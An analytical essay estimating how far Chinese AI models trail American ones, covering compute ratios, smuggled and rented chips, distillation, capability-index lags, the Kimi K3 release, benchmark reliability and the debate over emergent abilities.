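A developer with few customers can put a larger share of its chips into research. Suppose Leader has 100 chips and uses half of them to serve users, as OpenAI did in 2025, while Follower has 10 and uses 2. Leader then has 50 chips for research and Follower has 8, a ratio of about six. The ratio could instead rise above ten if Follower has a very popular product, such as ByteDance's chatbot Doubao, which has 345 million monthly users.

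Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have disclosed their R&D compute spending because they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI therefore spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai. These ratios may be somewhat too high, since Z.ai's figure covers only what it paid to outside suppliers. Both companies are also small, and OpenAI's lead over ByteDance or Alibaba is probably much smaller.

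The ratios are smaller for final training runs. Applying Denain and Wu's percentages gives about $480 million for OpenAI, $32 million for MiniMax and $27 million for Z.ai, which puts OpenAI's spending at about 15 times MiniMax's and 18 times Z.ai's. Smaller ratios make sense in theory, because a company behind the frontier can see which ideas worked for others, so it should be able to skip many of the experiments and spend more on the run itself.

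But the evidence for that theory is weak. Z.ai's share for final runs was hardly larger than OpenAI's. MiniMax's was more than twice as large, but much of that went to a video generator, and without it the share could be as low as 12%. Both companies clearly still need experiments, even when they copy the leaders.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also get compute that American export controls are supposed to deny them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Without those chips, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be about 50% higher.

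The 90% interval for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers guessed that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and the size of their orders, and the two estimates overlapped substantially. China's total would have been 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the low end of the interval and 2.8 million at the high end, so uncertainty about smuggling alone changes the national ratio by almost a factor of two.

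Renting chips abroad may now matter more than smuggling them. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire expected output for the year. But the forecast dates from October, before the US extended its chip controls to remote use.

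### Three ways to keep up with less compute

In April 2026, Ho asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could catch up by using their compute more efficiently. A method narrows the gap only if it helps these developers more than it helps the leaders. If both sides become three times as efficient, the leaders keep their tenfold advantage.

Companies with less compute may invent better methods than the leaders. Scarcity gives them a reason to try, and a failed training run costs less when it is small. DeepSeek has produced several influential techniques for saving memory and compute. But most new ideas need testing at scale, which takes chips. The leading American companies also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important innovations,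 including reasoning models, and concludes that the search for better methods probably favours the side with more compute.

Developers with less compute can also copy the leaders' methods, a form of diffusion. Much of the benefit comes from knowing that something can work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of o1. One of these models, DeepSeek-R1, used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute.

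Ho still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep improving during that time. Leaders also learn from followers, particularly when the followers publish their models. This objection is fair if leaders learn much this way, but a company that is ahead usually has less to learn, so diffusion probably still helps Follower somewhat more.

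Ho finds the third route, distillation from a stronger model's outputs, the most promising. One piece of evidence is that DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The table includes only the parameters active for each piece of text.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
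| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

To reach the same scores as ordinary models, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute on GPQA and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Ho is suspicious of such a large difference between two tests and thinks it reflects the tests more than distillation. The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses more than half on the other two tests.

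Broader evidence suggests a more modest gain. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Its developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for a factor of six at most. OpenAI's small models are another example. They probably have several times fewer parameters than the corresponding large ones, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini does much worse on some benchmarks.

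Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges. But distilled models often do worse outside the benchmarks their developers had in mind, particularly on factual knowledge. A follower also still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

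Ho's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it. If distillation made Follower three times as efficient, the effective compute ratio would fall from 10 to 3.3. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, the lag would fall from 12 months to about six. Distillation works only as long as Leader sells access to its models.

### How quickly followers catch up

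Another way to estimate the combined effect is to measure how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls after a developer first reaches it. Based on Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and models' scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, this compute fell roughly 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. This catch-up progress is faster than the estimated 2.8-fold a year because it includes distillation, copying and better training after the first stage.

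If the compute needed for Leader's present capability falls 20-fold a year and Follower's training compute grows fivefold a year, Follower's shortage of compute for that capability shrinks 100-fold a year. A tenfold shortage would therefore put Follower six months behind Leader.

The estimate is very unreliable. The estimated annual fall ranges from twofold to 30,000-fold, depending on the level of the index. Newer models have had more training aimed at benchmarks, which makes catching up look easier than it is. Reasoning models also use some of their compute while answering, so the fall in training compute overstates the fall in total compute. But the data leave out many proprietary models whose training compute is unknown, which may make the estimate too low. Even critics of the method accept that catch-up progress is considerably faster than threefold a year. Still, a plausible range of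 2- to 200-fold implies a lag of 12 months at one end and four months at the other, which is too wide to show whether a follower gets a great deal of help or hardly any.

### What a seven-month lag implies

The lag formula can also run backwards. If effective compute grows by a factor of G a year, a steady lag implies

effective ratio = G^(lag in years)

On Epoch AI's capability index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. With tenfold annual growth, that lag implies an effective ratio of 10^(7/12), or about 3.8. If the chip ratio is ten, something has reduced it by a factor of about 2.6.

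Several small differences are enough to do this. The table treats Leader and Follower as countries and uses invented numbers.

| Step | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Follower rents 2 more abroad | 100 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Best developer has 20% of Leader's chips, 25% of Follower's | 20 | 3 | 6.7 |
| It uses 50% for research in Leader, 60% in Follower | 10 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
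| Distillation makes Follower 1.5 times as efficient | 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

None of these assumptions is extreme, and the gain from distillation is well below Ho's guess. Many other combinations would also produce a seven-month lag, as would distillation alone, so the lag can't show which channel matters most.

It may not even show that the ratio has shrunk, because the result depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows.

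| Lag | Effective ratio at 3x growth a year | At 10x | At 50x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 9 months | 2.3 | 5.6 | 19 |

At 50-fold growth, which follows from Ho's guess about software progress, a seven-month lag implies an effective ratio of almost exactly ten, the same as the chip ratio, so there would be no difference to explain. The starting chip ratio is just as uncertain. If it is seven, a factor of less than two is enough to explain the difference, while a ratio of 25 would require a factor of more than six.

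The estimated lag could be too short, because Chinese models may do better on benchmarks than in general use if their developers rely heavily on distillation, and because American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The formula also assumes that growth and the effective ratio have been steady for long enough to produce a steady lag, which the figures for 2026 make doubtful.

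Even if 3.8 is right, it applies only to training the best models. Distillation can give Follower a model almost as good as Leader's, but it can't provide the chips to run it, so Leader could still run many times more copies.

US restrictions may soon provide a better test than the formula. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, reports that in November the American government and AI companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. If these channels account for most of the difference between the tenfold chip advantage and the 3.8-fold effective advantage, and the restrictions work, China's lag should grow from seven months towards twelve. If the lag is short mainly because effective compute grows much faster than tenfold a year, losing these channels should lengthen the lag by less.

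## What the record of US and Chinese models shows

Estimates published in 2026 put Chinese models one to eight months behind American ones, or 1% to 15% behind. The estimates mostly cover the same few companies, so the spread comes largely from what each one measures and on which day.

### Lags in months

The seven-month lag used above comes from Epoch AI's capability index, the ECI. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months. The data end in December 2025.

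Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. This is nearly a comparison of China and the US, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. The two averages aren't very consistent, since 8 points is about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. One reason may be that the gap is smallest on the day a Chinese model is released, then grows with each American release until the next Chinese one.

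The same scores give a rough history of the gap. The table lists seven releases that set a Chinese record on the index, each alongside the best public American model at the time. Kimi K3's score is an estimate by scaling01.

| Date | Chinese model | American model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (145.8) | Grok 4 (147.4) | 1.6 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 7.0 |
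| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 6.0 |
| 31 March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus (149.1) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 8.6 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 (149.9) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 7.8 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (155.5) | Claude Fable 5 (160) | 4.5 |

The gap grew in the second half of 2025 and has shrunk since March 2026. Some of this movement is noise, because the uncertainty interval around a single model's score is about ten points wide. However, part of that error probably moves all the scores together.

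The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes its own estimates by running the models and scoring them with a method similar to the ECI's. In April, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, the best American model in that comparison, had roughly 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of about six months, because GLM-5.2 came out in June and performed like GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

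The lag in hacking ability has probably shortened. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks that each test one skill, and the 7-month estimate comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI considers the network evidence weaker because it tested fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

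### Gaps in percent

News reports more often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound very small. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" by March, when it was 2.7%. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 then had 1,503 points and led the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0. In February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had been 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1.

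Scores of this size are typical of Arena, an Elo-style leaderboard based on people's choices between two models' answers. If the scores come from Arena, the gap is better measured in points than in percentages, which mean very little because the scale has no natural zero. A lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which implies that people prefer the American model's answer 56% of the time. The 0.4% lead in February 2025 was about 6 points, which implies a preference rate of 51%. On this measure the models are close, but the gap grew over the 13 months.

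Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, reports the fastest convergence. It estimated the gap at 10 to 15% over the previous year, 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the figure at about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Neither article explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates the percentage. If it compares scores on tests with a maximum, much of the fall could come from American models nearing that maximum.

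The choice of measure alone can also produce a difference as large as the one between 6% and 3%. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), which tracked 447 models, calculated the March gap in three ways and got results from 1.4% to 6.8%.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, although all three were less than two months old. Many people concluded that China had caught up.

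K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. scaling01 therefore calculates a backward lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on this index.

The ECI gives a much longer lag for K3. Using early results from Epoch AI and some of Moonshot's own, scaling01 estimates K3's score at 155.5. That is between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The 90% interval is 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores from May, those values correspond to American models from December 2025 and late April 2026, so the lag could plausibly be anywhere from three to seven months.

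The two indices disagree mainly because they test different things. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at these. The ECI also includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 was behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. A model's score on one index usually predicts its score on the other quite well, but K3's Artificial Analysis score predicts an ECI of 158.3, almost three points above the estimate from its actual results. K3 therefore seems stronger on the popular tests than in general.

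Even the direction of the gap depends on the index. If scaling01's trend lines continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

The forward lag is longer still. scaling01 puts Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations on 7 April, at about 161 on the ECI, 5.5 points above K3. If the trend for China as a whole continues, a Chinese model will reach that level around 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview (with an interval of roughly 9 to 14 months). The backward lag is shorter because it leaves out Mythos Preview's jump. However, the forward lag depends on a forecast, and the forecasts for individual companies give earlier dates, 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai.

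K3 looks further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best public models. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. The best American models gained full control (the ability to run any code) in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none.

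These results don't mean that progress in China has stalled. GLM-5.2, released only a month before K3 by another Chinese company, had reached step 11 on the same network.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so developers could hardly have trained for those two. Z.ai likewise placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

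American companies exaggerate their models' results too. SPAR compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. That comparison can't show whether a developer left out benchmarks on which its model did badly, which seems to have been the bigger problem with DeepSeek's report. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to lead, but its conclusions about hacking are supported by similar ones from a British institute.

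Test ceilings also make the models look closer. The next table shows by how many percentage points the best public American model in each CAISI comparison led the Chinese model. The first column uses Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI (2025) judged the best Chinese model at the time, and the others use DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

| Test | November 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME (school mathematics) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
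| GPQA (science questions) | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing programs) | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | – | 34 | 36 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | – | 39 | 31 |

The gap shrank steadily only in school mathematics, where by July the American model scored 100% and the Chinese model 99%. On PortBench, where the best American model scored 78%, the gap is very large and did not close between April and July.

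scaling01 thinks Chinese models should be especially weak at hacking if they owe much of their ability to distillation. American developers block most requests for help with it, so there are few answers to copy. The evidence is mixed. K3's results fit this theory, but CAISI put GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, which is the opposite of what it predicts.

Release dates also distort the comparison. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September, after several new American models came out. The ECI gap grew from 6.1 to 7.8 points in three days in April, when GPT-5.5 Pro followed Kimi K2.6. Measuring the gap on the day of a Chinese release, as the ECI table above does, will give a smaller number than measuring it a few weeks later.

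American companies also have models that the public can't use. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its limited release. If it had been public on 20 April, the gap to Kimi K2.6 would have been 9.4 points instead of 6.1. scaling01 says American companies also test their models' safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide about another month of their lead. Most of these distortions make Chinese models look closer than they are, so the true lag is probably longer than the ECI estimates.

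### Capability and compute side by side

Testing the constant-gap view requires both scores and compute figures for the leading models on each side. The most recent pair of models with good data on both dates from the summer of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5 and Alibaba used 4.8 × 10^24 to train Qwen3-235B, a ratio of 14. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points, GPT-5 should have been about 11 points ahead. It was 4 points ahead, which would correspond to a compute ratio of only 2.6.

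xAI's Grok 4 fits even less well. Epoch AI estimates that it used about a hundred times as much training compute as Qwen3-235B, which should give it a lead of 20 points, but it led by less than 2. It also scored lower than GPT-5 despite using almost eight times as much compute. The compute estimates for both American models are speculative, but it is hard to believe they are wrong by enough to explain Grok 4's result. For individual models, a developer's skill in using compute matters as much as the amount it has.

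Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released a year later, with 5.8 × 10^24. An increase of that size should add less than 2 points to the ECI, but the score rose by about 9. Better methods, distillation and training aimed at the benchmarks must account for the rest. Over the same year, American developers probably increased their training compute much faster, which would have raised the ratio of American to Chinese compute per training run.

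Nobody outside the companies knows how much the newest US and Chinese models differ in compute. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for any leading American model since GPT-5, or for the best Chinese models since Kimi K2.5. The comparison therefore excludes the newest models, whose scores are the most interesting.

### Do the data favour any of the three views?

The ECI data don't strongly favour a constant, shrinking or widening gap. A straight line fitted to the seven gaps in the table rises by almost 4 points a year, which looks like widening, but the 95% interval for that slope runs from a fall of about 4 points a year to a rise of about 11. Without the first row, the line falls by 3 points a year, which looks like narrowing. The gap is unlikely to be closing within a year or two, but the data are compatible with slow narrowing, no change or quite rapid widening.

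More data of the same kind would help only slowly. Suppose the national compute ratio rose from 5 to 7 in a year, roughly the change between the estimates for 2024 and 2026. Under the log-linear relation, this would widen the gap by 1.5 points. With about seven Chinese records a year and the present scatter, detecting a steady drift of 1.5 points a year would take around two and a half years. By then the ratio would have changed again, and a researcher would still have to separate the effect of the rising ratio from any widening that would have happened at a fixed ratio.

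The lags are a little more informative about change over time, but not about the shape of returns. Most independent estimates for 2026 are between four and eight months, and the summer estimates are shorter than the spring ones. Faster progress on both sides, better distillation or a smaller compute ratio could explain the shortening, but the supply of chips gives little reason to think the ratio has fallen.

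The measured lag is also a poor test of what compute does because it partly reflects help from the United States. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models for research. If American progress slowed down, much of this help would shrink too. They therefore ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, which the present lag doesn't show.

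### What Chinese researchers and developers expect

Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind the US before DeepSeek's breakthrough and is now two to three months behind. His earlier figure is longer than any lag in Epoch AI's data, which begin in 2023. His current figure matches the Artificial Analysis trend but is shorter than nearly every independent estimate, so he probably exaggerates how much the gap has narrowed.

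Others in the same article are less confident. The Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie says that China still has to catch up in high-end chips, the basic design of AI systems and the wider technology ecosystem, and needs more breakthroughs of its own. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a government research academy, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. Yu's description fits CAISI's results better than Zhang's does.

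The developers have recently become more pessimistic. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind and would fall to nine months behind without any distillation. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, this implies that distillation makes DeepSeek 1.8 to 3.2 times as efficient, close to the factor of "several" that Ho guessed.

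The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. New US limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. This makes the forecast that Z.ai would match Mythos Preview by the end of December look optimistic. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November, and says a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size.

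Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Its newest model would then be six months old on average instead of three. That would add about three months to its average lag, even if every new model came as close to the American frontier on its release day as K3 did.

These accounts come from unnamed people, and Chinese companies may have reasons to overstate the damage, such as discouraging further restrictions or excusing a late product. Even so, the lag may well grow in 2027. A longer lag would be weak evidence that the gap widens at a constant compute ratio, because the restrictions are meant to raise that ratio.

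## Whether capabilities jump or rise smoothly with compute

A lag of some months is a small disadvantage for Follower if its model is slightly worse at everything. The disadvantage is much larger if some abilities appear suddenly at a certain amount of compute, because a developer just below that amount lacks them altogether. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often this happens.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

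*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no simple arithmetic right until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

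One of their examples is close to a test of Leader and Follower. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Google's PaLM did no better than chance when trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but beat chance with 2.5 × 10^24, about eight times as much. GPT-3 had also failed at 3 × 10^23, and its developers had suspected that its design was the cause, but more compute turned out to be enough to beat chance.

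In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attributed sudden jumps in capability to the scoring rules. Suppose an answer has five digits and earns a point only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 59%. When they rescored the same GPT-3 answers by the number of wrong digits, the jump disappeared. They also tested the small models on more questions and found that their accuracy was low but not zero. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

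Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, loss was already falling while scores were still flat. But they thought harsh scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't show why accuracy on the individual steps of a solution suddenly rises above chance.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found milder jumps. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same text and compared their loss with their scores on 12 tests. Eight scores improved steadily from the start. The other four, on exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. The threshold remained when they scored the two exams by the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which is a continuous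 measure.

This is good evidence that some thresholds are real. But models with the same loss scored about equally well whatever their size, so the threshold was in loss rather than compute. Better data or methods can also lower loss. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the largest GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more and better-filtered text. Meta released LLaMA-13B eight months after Wei and colleagues suggested that such tests might require the compute of the largest models.

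### Skills that appear by chance

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that smoother scoring removes some jumps but not others. Luck in training may explain many of those that remain. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add, then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. Models of the same size, differing only in their random seed, fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually.

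Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw the same thing during training. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The ability to repeat an earlier sequence appeared abruptly and at unpredictable times, but sooner on average in the larger models. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it, while some smaller models never did. The skill appeared when the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the skill at once.

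If this also holds for large models, a compute deficit lowers the odds of a skill without ruling it out. For example, if a training run teaches Leader's model a certain skill 90% of the time and Follower's 60% of the time, then only Leader has the skill in 36% of cases, only Follower has it in 6%, and both have it in 54%. However, these experiments used very small models and simple skills, and nobody repeats a frontier training run ten times to measure how much the result depends on chance.

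A benchmark tests many skills, so the average score can rise smoothly even if each skill appears abruptly. That would explain why Zhang and colleagues found smooth curves for the best scores at each level of compute. A user who needs one particular skill may still see a jump in that skill.

### A task with many steps

Success on long tasks can appear to jump even if nothing in the model changes suddenly. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and Leader gets each step wrong 1% of the time. Leader's chance of finishing is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the error rate falls with compute as the reducible loss does, with an exponent of 0.155, then Follower, with a tenth of Leader's compute, gets each step wrong 1.43% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.9857^100, or about 24%.

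Progress looks steep on a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row. If a developer's accuracy on each step rises from 95% to 98.8% as its compute grows 10,000-fold, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.6% to 30%. On a test of only 50 such tasks, its score before the increase would probably be zero.

Follower's success rate nevertheless stays within 13 percentage points of Leader's, however long the task, because it is roughly Leader's rate raised to the power 1.43. At 500 steps, both almost always fail, with success rates of 0.07% for Follower and 0.7% for Leader.

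For a tenfold deficit to block the task, errors must depend much more strongly on compute.

| Effect of ten times less compute on errors | Follower's error per step | Follower's success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.43 times as many (exponent 0.155, as for loss) | 1.43% | 24% |
| 2.8 times as many (exponent 0.45, as for task horizons) | 2.8% | 6% |
| 10 times as many (exponent 1) | 10% | 0.003% |

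A developer can also be nearly blocked by having too few attempts. If a computer can check the result, both developers can keep trying, and with ten attempts each, Leader succeeds at least once 99% of the time and Follower 93%. But attempts take compute too. If Follower has enough compute for only one attempt to Leader's ten, Follower succeeds 24% of the time and Leader 99%.

All this assumes that the risk of failure is the same at every step. The philosopher Toby Ord found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk fitted METR's data well, but he has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. With the rates of decline that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites for the best models, Follower would succeed 25 to 29% of the time instead of 24%. But according to the same paper, the apparent decline could come from mixing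 easy and hard tasks, because agents that get far into a task may have been given an easy one.

Real models may also correct their mistakes, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) notes, and this could matter more. If both developers' models repaired half of their errors, Leader would succeed 61% of the time and Follower 49%. If Leader's model instead repaired 80%, Leader would succeed 82% of the time and Follower still 49%. If the ability to notice errors appeared only in larger models, it could therefore open a much wider gap than the difference in error rates would alone.

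### Reasoning models

The clearest jump in recent years came from a new method, training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, the first reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and very roughly ten times as much to match it on mathematics tests. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the original models.

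Part of the gain still came from the compute used to answer questions. In one pair of Claude models, about half of the gain came from the new training and half from thinking for longer, which multiplied the amount of text the model produced by 10 to 20. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement.

A method equivalent to ten times the compute changes the gap only while one side lacks it. If Leader adopts it first, the effective compute ratio rises from 10 to 100, and Leader's advantage grows from 10 index points to 20, assuming ten points for each tenfold increase. The advantage returns to 10 points when Follower copies the method. If Follower adopts it first, the two are level until Leader adopts it too.

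The scores behind Epoch AI's index show a similar rise and fall.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | Qwen2-72B (125.3) | 4.7 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini (136.6) | Qwen2-72B (125.3) | 11.3 |
| 26 December 2024 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | 9.6 |
| 20 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 3.0 |

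Each score is uncertain by several points, so the exact gaps are unreliable. But the gap more than doubled in a day and had closed again about four months later, when DeepSeek released a reasoning model that had used perhaps a tenth of o1's training compute. The compute deficit delayed the new ability but didn't prevent it. The first Chinese model to score higher than o1 itself was a version of Qwen3-235B in July 2025, seven months after o1's full release.

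### The faster rise since 2024

Reasoning models also started the faster trend described earlier, in which the record on the index has risen 14 points a year instead of 6. Training compute had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so a surge in compute is not an obvious explanation.

A change in method explains the speed-up better than more compute does, though compute soon increased too. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The speed-up was clear in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but absent from WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools. More compute alone should have helped on all three. Reinforcement learning also started as a small share of training compute, so developers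 could increase it very quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep up that pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure.

The date of the change is not quite settled either. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The estimate can easily be wrong by several months because there are so few record-setting models, but something other than reasoning models may also have begun to speed up progress first.

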